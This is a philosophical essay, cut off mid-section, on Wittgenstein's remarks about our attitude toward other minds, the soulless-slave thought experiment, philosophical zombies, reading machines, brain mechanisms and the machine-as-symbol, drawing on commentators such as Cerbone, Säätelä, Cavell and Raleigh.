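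Wittgenstein says that "I believe that he is not an automaton" makes no sense so far, if one says it "just like that". Cerbone (2019), in *All Souls*, shows why Wittgenstein needs the qualification. In his example, performers at a carnival pose as statues among mechanical figures that look very much like them, and occasionally one of them moves and startles the passers-by. A father notices slight strain around one statue's eyes and tells his son that he believes that one is not an automaton. Here the sentence makes sense, because it tells the boy something, the father has evidence for it, and he may be wrong.

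Techio follows the British philosopher Peter Winch in doubting that Wittgenstein meant "attitude" and "opinion" as technical terms. What matters is that the attitude comes first, since we can ask whether a man is in pain or pretending only if we already treat him as a person. If we had real grounds to suspect he was a machine, we would stop asking whether he was pretending. Techio contrasts this with Descartes, who looked out of a window at people in the street and held that, strictly speaking, he did not see men but judged that they were men. Descartes treats recognizing people as a conclusion from something more basic, while Wittgenstein treats it as the starting point for our conclusions about them.

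Wittgenstein concedes that he could always say that a human being is an automaton, and that he could have learnt this at school, in physiology. But he says it would still not influence his attitude towards anyone else, and adds that he can say the same of himself. These remarks are in the second volume of *Last Writings on the Philosophy of Psychology*, in the manuscript that contains the phrase "attitude toward a human".

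Säätelä takes the physiology lesson to be about how the body works. A pupil might come to believe that nerves, glands and muscles are entirely a mechanism and still comfort his little sister when she falls over. On this reading, "automaton" doesn't mean the same in the classroom as in the street. Wittgenstein's remark about himself supports Säätelä, because no one could learn from a teacher that they themselves had no feelings.

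The concession narrows Wittgenstein's objection to describing humans as machines. He can accept a physiology that treats the whole body as a mechanism, but he denies that it would give anyone a reason to look at the children in the street differently.

On the same page Wittgenstein writes that the attitude comes before the opinion. An opinion can be wrong, but of the attitude he asks, "what would an error look like here?" He suggests belief in God as another attitude. The comparison is risky, since many people think belief in God is an error. Säätelä defends it by saying that someone who loses his faith changes as a person, in how he reacts and understands things, which need not happen when he changes an opinion. That may describe loss of faith well, but it doesn't prove that the faith could not have been mistaken.

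### Mill's inference

Wittgenstein opposes the view of John Stuart Mill, who wrote that he must believe other human beings either "to be alive, or to be automatons". Säätelä thinks that Wittgenstein may have had this sentence in mind. Mill chose between the two by the argument from analogy. I know from my own case that an injury leads to a feeling and that the feeling leads to a cry. In other people I observe the injury and the cry but never the feeling. Since the injury and the cry are the same as in my own case, I infer that other people have the feeling too. Bertrand Russell defended a version of the argument in 1948.

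Wittgenstein makes the familiar objection that a single case is thin evidence for a rule about everybody. In section 293 of the *Investigations*, he asks how he can generalise the one case "so irresponsibly". He also objects that nobody infers other people's pain from their own. In *Zettel* he addresses someone who says that he nurses a groaning man because he has learnt that he himself groans when he is in pain. Wittgenstein replies that since the speaker draws no such conclusion, we can leave out the justification by analogy. People tend the sore place on another person's body as well as on their own before they have any language, and talk about pain grows out of this behaviour.

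According to Weiberg, Trächtler goes further and holds that the attitude is part of our concept of a human being. We can speak of knowledge only where we could in principle justify or refute an assumption, and we can do neither with the "assumption" that other people have souls. An essay on *Remarks on the Philosophy of Psychology* in The New York Review of Books cites a gentler example, in which Wittgenstein asks whether he believes in a soul in someone else when he looks into that person's eyes "with astonishment and delight".

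A defender of Mill can answer that Wittgenstein has confused how people form a conviction with what justifies it. A motorist trusts his brakes without thinking about friction, but friction is still the reason he is right to trust them. Wittgenstein has a partial reply. A nurse tells a doctor that a patient is groaning, and they decide to give him more painkiller. Someone objects that they are tacitly presupposing that the groans express pain. Wittgenstein asks, "Doesn't a presupposition imply a doubt?", and points out that doubt may be entirely absent. He is right about the nurse and the doctor, but his reply only explains why other people don't ask for a justification, and a sceptic who does doubt still needs one.

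The American philosopher Daniel Dennett said that we take the "intentional stance" towards something when we predict what it will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting sensibly on them. According to Cerbone, a slight shift of emphasis is enough to find this stance in Wittgenstein's remark about attitudes. A stance, however, is a policy, which people can adopt towards a chess program and drop when another policy works better. Dennett even allowed that our concept of a person might become obsolete. In Cerbone's preferred reading of Wittgenstein, the attitude is the background against which any opinion about another person makes sense, so it doesn't have to be justified by successful predictions.

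### The soulless tribe

Wittgenstein then asked what would follow if a whole people lacked this attitude towards some of the human beings they lived with. He discussed the case in his lectures of 1946–47 and included it in the first volume of *Remarks on the Philosophy of Psychology*, which he dictated in the autumn of 1947. It appears again in *Zettel*, where he calls it an auxiliary construction.

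Wittgenstein imagines that we want to enslave a tribe. The government and the scientists announce that its people have no souls, so we may use them for any purpose. We still take an interest in what they say, because we have to give them orders and get reports from them. Their complaints of pain, illness and low spirits also matter to us, because we want to keep them fit for work. They even make good subjects for psychological experiments, because they react, verbally and otherwise, exactly as people with souls do.

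Then we teach the slaves arithmetic. In time they can sit for a while looking thoughtful, without writing or speaking, and then give the answer to a multiplication. We are tempted to picture the calculation as having sunk below the surface of some water and continuing there. We need a way to order them to calculate in their heads and to ask how far they have got. Everything we say to one another about mental arithmetic is useful to us when the slaves say it. If one of us suggests that these creatures must have some kind of soul in which this goes on, the rest laugh at him.

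The example of the tribe seems to work like an auxiliary line in a geometric proof, making the point easier to see by separating the statement "they have no souls" from everything that would normally go with it. The masters apply our whole psychological vocabulary to the slaves, on the same occasions as we would, so it is hard to say what they are denying. They may say that the slaves lack an inner ingredient, but this ingredient plays no part in teaching the slaves, questioning them or predicting what they will do. The man whom the others laugh at has the same difficulty, because so far he has added only a picture. In section 422 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein compares believing that men have souls with believing that a substance contains two carbon rings. In both cases, he says, a picture is in the foreground, but its application is far in the background.

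In his review *Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, Malcolm (1954) reports a harsher version from Wittgenstein's lectures. In it, masters have the idea that their slaves are automata, although the slaves have human bodies, behave like their masters and speak the same language. The masters could watch a slave die screaming and feel no more horror than if part of the roof had fallen on a machine. Malcolm concludes that these masters differ from us in attitude, not in "believing or expecting different facts".

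### What is wrong with the masters?

The natural answer is that the masters are wrong about a fact, because the slaves feel pain and the masters think they don't. Cerbone asks how a scientific inquiry could settle this. Suppose scientists find the same brain activity in slaves and masters when they report pain. The masters already accept that the slaves react in every way like people with souls, so they may not be persuaded by another similarity.

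Cerbone also imagines the opposite result. When a master reports pain, a certain region of his brain becomes active. When a slave does, only the half that controls the movements that go with pain becomes active. The scientists then give both groups curare, which paralyses the muscles without dulling pain, and only the masters still report pain. This would be some evidence that slaves are talking about how their bodies move when they talk about pain. Cerbone asks whether it would then be all right to whip them to get more work out of them, and he clearly thinks not. He expects that the slaves would have resented having to wait for the results even if the tests had come out in their favour.

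So the masters don't need more knowledge of brains. William Brenner, whom Cerbone discusses, says that the slaves do in fact sometimes suffer pain and that the masters know this. Yet he denies that the masters are mistaken in insisting that the slaves are automata. Cerbone cannot see how to reconcile these claims. It may help to separate two things a master might say. The masters have the ordinary grounds for a particular claim such as "This slave is in pain", and in the *Zettel* version they act on such claims to keep the slaves fit for work. A master who denied that claim while the slave screamed in front of him would be wrong by his own standards. The masters have no such standards for "The slaves are automata", which seems closer to a declaration of how they mean to treat the slaves.

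Cerbone is also puzzled that Wittgenstein took the tribe seriously. Wittgenstein had said in the *Investigations* that a wriggling fly is enough for talk of pain to make sense, and the slaves surely give us more reason to talk of it.

Säätelä agrees that the masters lack no information and that "error" is the wrong word for their condition. They lack a web of human relationships with their slaves, and Winch held that an attitude towards a soul can show itself only within such a web. Säätelä doubts, though, that Wittgenstein seriously believed such a tribe was possible. He cites the philosopher David Cockburn, who thinks that anyone who finds the case clear has failed to see how extraordinary it is. The masters would be so alien to us that we could hardly say what judgements they make about their slaves. Säätelä treats the tribe as another limiting case, and thinks we can learn something about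 the limits of our concept of a person from our trouble in filling in the details.

It is hard to describe in detail a master who sees his slaves as automata. He talks to them all day, and to get any work done he has to keep track of when a slave is joking, has misunderstood an order or is pretending to be ill. People may swear at a printing press, but they don't suspect it of pretending to be ill. The master would have to deal with his slaves in this way for years without once smiling or losing his temper as he would with a person.

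Säätelä also questions whether we could criticise the masters morally, because their reactions are so unlike ours. This is harder to accept, since it implies that sufficiently bad people are beyond moral criticism.

The American philosopher Stanley Cavell gives a different answer in *The Claim of Reason*. He found actual slavery frightening because slaveowners enslave people "whom they know, or all but know, to be human beings". When we say that slaveowners don't regard slaves as human at all, we avoid admitting that they know this, or nearly know it. Cavell thought the same about Nazism, which he called monstrous and unforgivable but not the conduct of monsters.

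Cerbone's historical examples support Cavell. As far as Cerbone could discover, the Nazis never denied that their victims felt pain. The camp officers' sadism depended on the victims feeling it, and the army gave extra alcohol to the soldiers who did the killing. Cerbone supposes that American slave owners got part of their pleasure from making slaves feel their power, and so would have found slaves without feelings less desirable. None of these people resemble Malcolm's masters, who watch a dying man as they would watch a broken machine.

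Cavell called the failure to see others as having souls "soul-blindness". He thought knowing that someone is suffering was not enough. The suffering makes a claim on me, and I have to acknowledge it by doing or revealing something. If I don't, I am avoiding or denying the other person, which is different from being ignorant of him.

Techio thinks Cavell would say that a whole society could be blind in this way, but that the blindness would brutalise the people who suffer from it. The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson accepted that we can sometimes take an "objective" attitude to a person, as something to manage, cure or avoid, but he thought that giving up our personal attitudes altogether would be a greater loss than we are willing or able to bear. Techio objects that a world without those attitudes would be very unwelcome but not impossible, and quotes Cavell's remark that "only a human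 being can behave inhumanly".

Cockburn and Cavell may both be right, since they have different people in mind. Perhaps nobody can describe Malcolm's masters fully and intelligibly, but Cavell's slaveowners are all too easy to describe, because they respond to their slaves as people in many small ways while still owning them.

### The zombie objection

Later philosophers based an argument on the supposition that opens section 420. Robert Kirk discussed "zombies" in *Zombies v. Materialists* (1974), and David Chalmers made them famous in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). A philosophical zombie is physically identical to a person and behaves in the same way but has no experience.

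1. We can conceive of a zombie without contradiction.
2. What we can conceive in this way is possible, at least in the widest sense of the word.
3. If zombies are possible, the physical facts do not by themselves guarantee that anyone is conscious.
4. So consciousness is something over and above the physical facts.

If section 420 is an attack on step 1, it looks like a poor one. My inability to hold on to a thought while children are playing in front of me is a fact about my psychology. Someone walking down a street will also find it hard to keep in mind that the pavement is travelling round the sun at thirty kilometres a second, and those words will come to seem empty too, even though they are true. Moreover, Chalmers doesn't doubt that his neighbours are conscious. He thinks the laws of nature tie experience to brains like ours, and claims only that there could have been a world without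 those laws, which he can believe while finding the children entirely alive.

A better reply for Wittgenstein is to ask what the man in the room has conceived. The claim that the pavement is moving has observable consequences, since astronomers use the earth's motion to explain the seasons and the apparent shifts of the stars. The claim that the children are zombies has none, because zombies are by definition observably identical to conscious people. The supposition seemed clear because the man pictured people with the fixed looks of a trance, who do behave differently from us. Without that picture, he has only the words "they lack consciousness", and he can't be using them as we do when someone has fainted.

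Chalmers would say that he knows what a zombie lacks because he has it himself. In section 412 Wittgenstein examines this thought. He imagines clutching his forehead and saying in astonishment that *this* is supposed to be produced by a process in the brain. He notices that his gaze at such a moment is vacant. The same sentence would not be paradoxical if he said it in an experiment, after someone had made him see a light by stimulating part of his brain. He therefore suspects that the feeling of a gulf between brain and consciousness comes from a peculiar way of staring, together with what he calls a "logical sleight-of-hand".

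This describes the mood very well, but a thought that comes in an odd mood can still be true. Wittgenstein says certain theorems of set theory make us giddy in the same way, but most mathematicians still accept them.

Section 420 therefore does not refute the zombie argument. Wittgenstein's earlier remark about five o'clock on the sun is a stronger objection. Just as "the same time as here" does not explain when it is five o'clock on the sun, "the thing that I have, but missing" does not explain when to say this of someone else. The disagreement is really about whether a person's own experience is enough to give the word "conscious" its meaning, and people who think it is will reject this objection too. Kirk himself later decided that zombies are inconceivable, but for a different reason, because they would require our experiences to play no part in our noticing or remembering them.

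### Do our attitudes create minds?

If the attitude comes before any opinion and cannot be an error, it may seem that whether someone has a mind depends on our reactions. Säätelä considers this as a charge of idealism, the view that things depend on how minds take them. The soulless tribe makes the charge pressing, because the masters' reactions and ours would lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same slave has a mind.

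Säätelä replies that we don't choose this attitude and can't abandon it at will. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection. Nobody chooses to find a joke funny either, yet a joke is funny only if it could make someone laugh.

He also says that although we show in our reactions that a fly is alive and a stone isn't, our attitude doesn't make the fly a living creature. This is the better answer, and it depends on distinguishing a concept from the things that fall under it. People had to agree on a way of measuring before "two metres long" meant anything, but their agreement didn't make any plank two metres long. Similarly, our reactions to cries and faces may give the word "pain" its meaning without making it true that anyone is in pain. Säätelä blurs the distinction when he says that the attitude is "constitutive of the object". Elsewhere he says only that the attitude is basic to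 our concept of a person, which is easier to defend.

Mulhall comes closer to what the critics fear. In a passage quoted by Techio, he writes that the humanity of all human beings "is in the hands of their fellows", who may refuse to acknowledge someone who meets every criterion. Taken literally, this would mean that the masters succeed in making their slaves less than human. Cavell avoids this consequence because he speaks of denying or avoiding another's humanity, which implies that the humanity is there. He thought that when another person's mind seems hidden, the obstacle is our own unwillingness or inability to see it, not the other person's body.

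The comparison with measuring has a limit. Two carpenters who disagree about a plank can measure it again, and both accept that this will settle the matter. Wittgenstein offers no similar way to settle a difference in attitude. He can call the masters brutal and say they are wrong when they deny that a screaming man is in pain, but he can't say that some test would prove their attitude mistaken.

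With human beings this may not matter much, because our reactions to one another mostly agree. They agree less about small animals. In *Zettel* Wittgenstein remarks that if he doubts whether a spider feels pain, it isn't because he doesn't know what to expect from it. He could know everything the spider would do and still not know how to regard it.

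## The reading machine and the search for a mechanism in the brain

Someone who thinks that something extra and hidden separates people from automata will probably look for it today in the brain rather than in a soul. Wittgenstein discusses this idea most fully in connection with reading, which is easier to examine than consciousness because most children plainly can't read at three and can at eight.

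Wittgenstein turns to reading in section 156 of the *Investigations*, during a discussion of understanding. A pupil watches someone write down a series of numbers and suddenly says that he can go on. Perhaps a formula occurred to him, but a formula can also occur to someone who doesn't understand it, so it is tempting to suppose that understanding is a further process hidden behind the formula. Wittgenstein thinks this temptation is easier to examine in the case of reading. He doesn't count understanding the text as part of reading, and uses the word only for turning print into sound and for similar activities such as taking dictation or playing from a score.

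In this sense a practised reader can read a newspaper aloud without a mistake while thinking of something else, and be unable to say afterwards what was in it. Wittgenstein says such a person functions as "a mere reading-machine". A beginner spells words out, guesses some of them and may know part of the passage by heart, in which case his teacher will say he isn't really reading.

### Which word did the pupil read first?

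Wittgenstein next imagines that we train human beings, or creatures of some other kind, to serve as reading machines. When the trainer shows a written word to a pupil who has learnt nothing yet, the pupil makes some sound, which is occasionally right. In the *Brown Book*, which Wittgenstein dictated in 1934–35, the word is "table". A bystander hears the pupil say it and remarks that he is reading, but the trainer calls it an accident. The pupil then gets the next words right too, and after a while the trainer says that he can read. Was the trainer wrong about "table", or did the pupil begin to read only later, and if so, with which word?

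According to Wittgenstein, the question of which word a pupil read first makes no sense until we define "the first word he reads". We could define it, for example, as the first in a run of fifty words that he gets right (a hundred in the *Brown Book*). The trainer also cannot say that perhaps the pupil was already reading when he said "table". "Perhaps" would imply that the trainer had missed something, but there is no doubt about what the pupil did. The change was in the pupil's behaviour over a period of time.

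Wittgenstein compares this with a row of closely spaced dots followed by a row of widely spaced ones. If the dots were holes in the revolving disc of a siren, we would hear a high note and then a low one. He asks when the low note begins. No single hole could mark its beginning, since pitch depends on the spacing between holes.

The question has a good answer for a pianola, a mechanical piano that plays from holes in a paper roll. A mechanic could say that the machine read only after he had connected certain parts by wires, and that the first letter it read was a *d*. For the pianola, "reading" refers to a working connection between the holes and the keys, which someone made at a particular time. For the trained pupil, "reading" meant reacting to written signs in certain ways, and nobody had mentioned a connection inside him.

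Wittgenstein's contrast between pianolas and pupils depends more on how we use the word "read" for each than on what they are made of. If we knew the pianola only by its sound, and it gradually improved from random notes to whole tunes, we would have the same trouble identifying the first note it read as we have with a pupil's first word.

The trainer's word "accident" sometimes states a fact about a single moment, when presumably the letters didn't cause the pupil to say "table", or didn't cause it in the right way. A boy who says "table" to every card he sees, for example, is not reading the card with "table" on it. This might seem to make reading depend on a mechanism after all. But a half-trained pupil might get this word right on most days and the next one wrong, and then neither "accident" nor "reading" is a good description. Knowing more about the causes would not make either of them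 better.

### What the reader notices

It seems natural to look for the difference between reading and pretending to read in the reader's experience before looking in the brain, because a person surely knows which he is doing. Wittgenstein describes a cheat who memorizes a Russian sentence and recites it while looking at the Cyrillic print. The cheat knows he is only pretending, and he has none of the sensations that usually go with reading.

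In other cases, a person reads without the usual sensations, or has them when it is unclear whether he is reading. A drug might give a fluent reader the feeling of reciting from memory while he correctly reads out a text he has never seen, and we would hardly conclude that he wasn't reading. Another drugged man looks at five marks that belong to no known alphabet and, with all the sensations of reading, says "above". People might disagree about whether he is reading. But if he says "evoba" when shown the marks in reverse order, and keeps giving each mark the same value in further tests, we would be inclined to say that he had made up an alphabet and was reading by it. His feelings are the same as before, but we change our minds because of how he deals with new arrangements of the marks.

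Wittgenstein next considers whether reading is deriving the sounds from the letters by a rule. The clearest example is a pupil who copies print into handwriting and looks up each letter in a table. If the pupil always wrote *b* for A and *c* for B, we would probably still say that he was deriving his copy from the table. But if he wrote *n* for the first A, *o* for the next and *p* for the one after that, it would be hard to say how his procedure differed from a random one. Wittgenstein compares the search for the essence of deriving with looking for the real artichoke by pulling off its leaves. He concludes that we use "read", like "derive", for a family of cases, and apply different criteria in different circumstances.

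People also say that when they read, they feel the letters causing them to say the words. Wittgenstein finds this odd, since we usually establish causes by experiment, for instance by observing which things regularly occur together. He suspects that the idea occurs to us mainly when we deliberately read slowly to see what happens. We then imagine that we feel "the movement of the lever which connects seeing the letters with speaking". So people picture a mechanism when they describe their experience, before they know anything about the brain.

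### Three claims about the mechanism

Wittgenstein thinks that when the beginner pretends to read a word and the fluent reader reads it, the same thing may go on in their consciousness. We then want to say that the difference must lie in the unconscious mind or the brain, where two different mechanisms operate. He answers that such mechanisms are "only hypotheses", models we construct to explain and summarise our observations.

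We observe that a fluent reader can read a new page and a beginner can't. If all we know about the reading mechanism is that whoever has it can do this, appealing to it explains very little. Molière's doctor gave the same kind of explanation when he said that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. To explain more, we would have to describe the mechanism independently of the reading it is supposed to produce.

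Readers can take three claims from these passages. The mildest is that "reading" does not mean having a certain mechanism in one's head. A stronger claim is that we don't know, before investigating, that there is such a mechanism. The strongest is that there may not be one.

The claim about what "reading" means is hard to deny. People taught children to read, and tested whether they could, for thousands of years without knowing what the brain did. If a surgeon found the usual reading mechanism in a man who could not make sense of any text, we would not say he could read.

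Raleigh accepts that we can tell who can read without knowing anything about brains, but he objects that this shows something only about our concept of reading. The ability itself may still depend on a mechanism. People correctly called glass fragile and salt soluble long before anyone knew that the arrangement of their molecules was responsible. Raleigh's objection is right, and it would refute Wittgenstein if he had inferred that the ability needs no mechanism. In section 157, however, Wittgenstein says that "this concept" was independent of any mechanism, so there, at least, he claims no more than his argument supports. Raleigh also considers this kind of interpretation, though he admits that he finds the remarks on reading especially hard to interpret.

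Section 149 is more difficult for Wittgenstein. He objects there to calling someone's knowledge of the alphabet a state of the mind. He argues that such a state ought to have two criteria, what the person does and how the apparatus that does it is constructed. Raleigh rejects this objection because we often say what a thing is disposed to do when we don't know how it is built. Wittgenstein may only have wanted to stop people from talking as if they already had the second criterion. If he meant that we may not speak of a state until we have that criterion, glass is a counterexample, since we can say how it is disposed to behave without knowing its structure.

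In section 158 Wittgenstein imagines an opponent who says that if we knew more about the nervous system, we could look into the pupil's brain and see that "the reading connexion has been set up". The opponent adds that it must be like that. Wittgenstein asks whether this "must" is a priori, meaning that we know it without investigation, or only probable, and then asks, "what do you know about these things?" If it is a priori, he says, it is a form of account that we find very convincing.

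Wittgenstein had explained part of the attraction of the idea of a mechanism in the brain in the *Brown Book*. We say "He can play chess" in the present tense, even when the man is asleep, so we seem to be describing his current state. We then suppose that this is a state of his brain, although, as Wittgenstein remarks, people "know next to nothing about such psycho-physiological correspondences". We imagine that the state must be like the mechanism of a pianola. Unlike a lock, which opens only with the key it was built for, a pianola can play any roll that someone punches for it, and we can open it up and see why.

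Wittgenstein was right that his opponent's claim that there "must" be a mechanism was not the result of research. But this point is limited, because anyone can agree that it took investigation to find out whether reading depends on the brain, and still accept a mechanism because of the results. Raleigh's position is roughly that we may be too hasty in claiming to know a priori that there is a mechanism, but that what we have since learnt about the brain makes the hypothesis extremely plausible.

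### Two plants and their seeds

The claim that there may be no mechanism depends mostly on an example from botany. Wittgenstein first worked it out in a manuscript he wrote between September and November 1937, and van Gennip's *On the Origin and Compilation of 'Cause and Effect'* describes this version. In it, examination reveals no difference between the seeds of two kinds of plant, A and B. Yet each seed always grows into the kind of plant it came from, so we can predict what will come up only if we know where the seed came from.

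Most people will insist that the seeds must differ inside in some way nobody has found yet, and that a seed's origin cannot be the cause. Wittgenstein takes this "must" and "cannot" to express an ideal of causal explanation that guides biologists' research. They do not count a seed's history as a cause unless it has left something behind in the seed. As van Gennip points out, Wittgenstein contrasts the "must" about seeds in the same manuscript with the "must" in "3 × 3 must be 9", which belongs to the rules of calculating. People have to find out by experiment how a seed is related to its plant.

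Ten years later Wittgenstein applied the example to the mind, in remarks that appear in *Zettel* as sections 608 to 611. Klagge's *Wittgenstein on Non-Mediative Causality* quotes them at length and dates their dictation to the late autumn of 1947. Wittgenstein writes that "no supposition seems to me more natural" than that no process in the brain is correlated with thinking, so that nobody could read someone's thoughts from his brain. He assumes that when he speaks or writes, a system of impulses correlated with his words goes out from his brain. But he asks why the system should continue further towards the centre, and why this order should not arise "out of chaos".

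This version of the example is bolder than the one from 1937, in which nobody could find a difference between the seeds, because now nothing in the seed corresponds to the plant. Wittgenstein infers that it is perfectly possible that some psychological phenomena can't be investigated physiologically, because nothing physiological corresponds to them.

Wittgenstein's main example is memory. He sees a man he saw years ago, recognises him and remembers his name. He asks why this must have a cause in his nervous system, and why the earlier meeting must have left a trace there. The meeting and the remembering might be connected by a regularity that skips the years between them, just as the parent plant and its offspring are. He accepts that this might overturn our idea of what a cause is, and thinks it "high time" that something did.

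Wittgenstein returns to reading in another example from *Zettel*, about a man who can repeat a text he hears only if he makes pencil marks on paper while he listens. Later he runs his eyes along the marks and recites the text. If someone changes or destroys some of the marks, the man gets stuck or can't find the words. Yet the marks are not writing, and no rules connect them with the words. Wittgenstein says that the text would not be stored in the marks, and he asks why it should be stored in our nervous system. This suggestion is more modest than the one about seeds, because the man does need his marks.

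Wittgenstein calls the belief that every psychological regularity has a matching physiological one "psychophysical parallelism", and he thinks it is a prejudice. In his view, people insist on a trace in the brain because they feel that letting one mental event lead to another without anything in the body to connect them would mean admitting the existence of a ghostly soul. Weiberg reports a similar explanation from Trächtler, that people mistakenly use the grammar of physiology to talk about the mind and so turn the soul into a kind of thing. On this account, the materialist who demands a trace and the believer in a ghostly soul both assume that something must connect the two mental events.

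We can describe without contradiction a world in which botanists search for centuries, find no difference between the seeds, and finally write laws that mention a seed's ancestry. But those botanists could never be sure that they had looked hard enough. The demand for a difference inside the seed may have started as an ideal, but botanists in our world have done very well by continuing to look for one. They found that what a seed grows into depends on its genes, which can be examined without knowing the seed's history.

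### Dyslexia and the brain

Raleigh challenges the suggestion that nothing in the brain need correspond to an ability like reading. Dyslexia is a lasting difficulty in reading words accurately and fluently, and Raleigh asks what scientists who study it could be studying, if not the inner mechanisms that fluent reading depends on.

Medicine offers even more direct evidence. A stroke towards the back of the left side of the brain can take away a person's ability to read but spare their speech and handwriting, so that they can write a note but can't read it afterwards. In people who can read, part of the same area responds especially strongly to print, and this response develops as children learn to read, so it is no longer a serious possibility that reading aloud arises out of chaos.

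This evidence is a weaker objection to the rest of what Wittgenstein wrote about reading. Researchers identify people with dyslexia by testing how they read, and nobody would diagnose it in a fluent reader because of an unusual brain scan. Researchers therefore need the concept of reading before they can decide which brains to compare. Brain evidence is also unlikely to show which word a pupil read first. The brain's response to print grows as a child practises, so anyone using it to date the start of reading would have to choose a threshold, much as Wittgenstein chose fifty words.

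The evidence from strokes doesn't refute the example of the man with the marks either, since damage to his paper makes him falter too. To show that the brain contains more than such marks, scientists would have to read something off from it, and to some extent they can. Computer programs trained on recordings from a person's brain can identify, within limits, which sentence the person is saying or the general subject of what they are hearing. Wittgenstein had already granted that impulses go out from the brain when we talk. He could therefore dismiss the results about speech, since the programs may be picking up signals to the lips and tongue, but he could not dismiss the results about listening in this way.

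He might reply that the programs also rely on history, because they first have to learn from earlier recordings matched with what the person was saying or hearing at the time. But once trained, they work from the brain's present activity. No amount of training would help a program tell apart two seeds that do not differ in any way.

Raleigh considers several less radical readings of the seeds passage and rejects them all. One draws on connectionism, the theory that the brain is a network of simple units whose knowledge is spread over the strengths of many connections, so there might be no particular structure for each thought. Raleigh replies that people who study such networks are investigating psychology physiologically, which Wittgenstein suggested might be impossible. Another reading draws on the view that what people think about depends partly on their surroundings, so two people with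 identical brains could have different thoughts. Raleigh replies that their bodies would still make the same sounds in the same circumstances, whereas the seeds grow into visibly different plants. He also rejects a comparison with identical radioactive atoms that decay at different times, because each atom has the same chance of decaying, while the seeds reliably do different things.

So Raleigh reads the passage literally and concludes that Wittgenstein was ambivalent about mechanistic explanations of the mind. In the *Blue Book* Wittgenstein had been fairly open to them. He allowed that we could give a sense to "thought takes place in our heads" if experiments established a correspondence between thoughts and brain processes, and that we might then find out the thoughts by observing the processes. But in 1947 he found it most natural to suppose that there was no such correspondence.

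These two passages could show that Wittgenstein changed his mind, or that he always regarded the matter as open and made a different guess in 1947. But Raleigh's word fits the later writings too. In *Zettel*, soon after the remarks on seeds, an opponent protests that nobody testing a machine would be content without a physiological explanation of its reactions. Wittgenstein asks who says that a living body is a machine in that sense. Yet in his late remark about the physiology lesson, he was willing to let science call a human being an automaton.

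Wittgenstein had less reason to resist the physiologists than he seems to have felt in 1947. They can discover the mechanism of reading without deciding what counts as reading correctly. A scan might help explain why a child looked at "saw" and said "was", but the scientists would have to be able to read the word themselves to know that the child had made a mistake.

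## The ideal machine whose movements seem fixed in advance

In the *Philosophical Grammar*, in the early 1930s, Wittgenstein used the example of a pianola to examine whether a mechanism can supply its own standard of right and wrong, without people having to provide one. It might appear that it can, because a faulty machine seems to make mistakes, like a child who reads "saw" as "was".

In a passage that Raleigh quotes, Wittgenstein considers the suggestion that sentences are parts of a psychological mechanism and act on it as the holes in a pianola's paper roll act on the keys and hammers. The roll seems to give orders that the instrument carries out, so we might say that the sense of a hole is its effect. Wittgenstein then supposes that the pianola is in bad condition and produces hisses and bangs. If the sense of the holes is their effect, they now mean hisses and bangs, so the pianola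 is playing them perfectly, and no pianola could ever play a wrong note.

We can't explain the sense of a pianola roll as its effect on a pianola in good condition, because we have to know what the roll is supposed to produce before we can tell which pianolas are in good condition. The same problem arises if we explain the sense of an order as its effect on an obedient man. Wittgenstein asks, "what is regarded as a criterion of obedience here?" An obedient man does what the order tells him, so we must understand the order before we can pick him out.

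A technician calls a player piano's working state good, and a leaking tube bad, because people built the instrument to play the notes that somebody punched into the roll. He could describe the working state without mentioning tunes, by saying that the bellows hold air, the tubes are clear, and each valve opens when its hole passes. Someone who had never heard music could work through that checklist, but it only describes the instrument's state and leaves out the purpose that makes the state good.

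The same book mentions two other machines, the Jacquard loom and the sewing machine. The loom weaves a pattern from a chain of punched cards. Wittgenstein thinks we are inclined to look for a mechanism of belief in which the believed sentence occurs as the cards occur in the loom, and to expect that describing this mechanism would at last express the thought fully. If someone asks what a thought is, we might also answer as we would about a sewing machine, by telling him to look at the stitch it is meant to sew and to treat everything else as optional. Wittgenstein replies that if the function of a thought is its effect, he isn't interested in it. Raleigh concludes that we can't separate correct answers from incorrect ones by knowing what causes them unless we take for granted what the answers mean, though one can accept this and still believe that there is a mechanism.

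### A machine that cannot bend

The pianola goes wrong because it is a real instrument. In section 193 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein considers a machine that seems unable to go wrong. Its action, he writes, "seems to be there in it from the start". Once we know the machine, its future movements seem as definite as objects already in a drawer that we will take out later. We talk as if the parts could move only this way and forget that they might bend, break off or melt.

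A drawing shows two gear wheels that mesh, a large one with forty teeth and a small one with twenty. Anyone who has learnt to read such drawings can work out, without thinking about the strength of steel, that when the large wheel turns once, the small one turns twice in the opposite direction. If someone builds the gears and several teeth snap off, the small wheel may turn less than twice, but nobody will correct the drawing.

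Here the drawing is what Wittgenstein calls a machine-as-symbol, which is a machine, or a picture of one, that we use to represent how it is meant to move, ignoring breakage and bending. A real machine can have the same role, as when an engineer turns a model by hand to show an apprentice how a clutch works. Wittgenstein compares giving someone such a drawing with telling him a number by saying it is the twenty-fifth in the series 1, 4, 9, 16, and so on. The listener works out that the number is 625, and the reader of the drawing works out the two turns, each by applying a technique he has learnt.

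An engineer predicting what an actual machine will do takes wear and heat into account. According to Wittgenstein, the idea that a machine's movements already lie in it, like objects in a drawer, occurs to us when we think about the machine as a symbol. The real machine could have moved in other ways, whereas the drawing seems to allow only one. We then imagine that the symbol must contain its movement "far more determinately" than any real machine does, as though the drawing showed gears made of a perfect steel. Wittgenstein agrees that the symbol's movement is fixed in advance in a different sense, but he thinks it is a mistake to treat this as a higher degree of the rigidity that real gears have. The small wheel in the drawing must turn twice because we count nothing else as reading the drawing correctly.

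In section 194 Wittgenstein discusses a phrase that encourages the mistake. We say that a machine at rest has the possibility of moving in a certain way. This possibility isn't the movement, and it doesn't seem to be just the play between a pin and its socket, which is only a physical condition for moving. So we come to think of it as "a shadow of the movement itself". It even seems closer to the movement than a picture would be, because we can doubt what a picture is a picture of, but not that the possibility of this movement is the possibility of this movement. This closeness means less than it seems to. We can test whether the pin has room to turn, but not whether its possibility of turning is a possibility of turning, since we used the movement to say which possibility we meant.

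Wittgenstein thinks we can keep talking in this way. In section 195 someone says that when he grasps the meaning of a word, its future use is "in a queer way" already present. Wittgenstein accepts everything but the words "in a queer way". He mentions someone who had been surprised as a child that a tailor could "sew a dress", because he thought this meant sewing one thread on to another, with no cloth. The phrase seemed strange only because the child imagined the wrong activity.

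### The pupil who writes 1004

Wittgenstein introduces the machine in the middle of a discussion of arithmetic. Floyd records that the version of the book he had finished by May 1937 ended at section 189, where someone asks whether an algebraic formula doesn't determine the steps. He then went on to discuss the machine.

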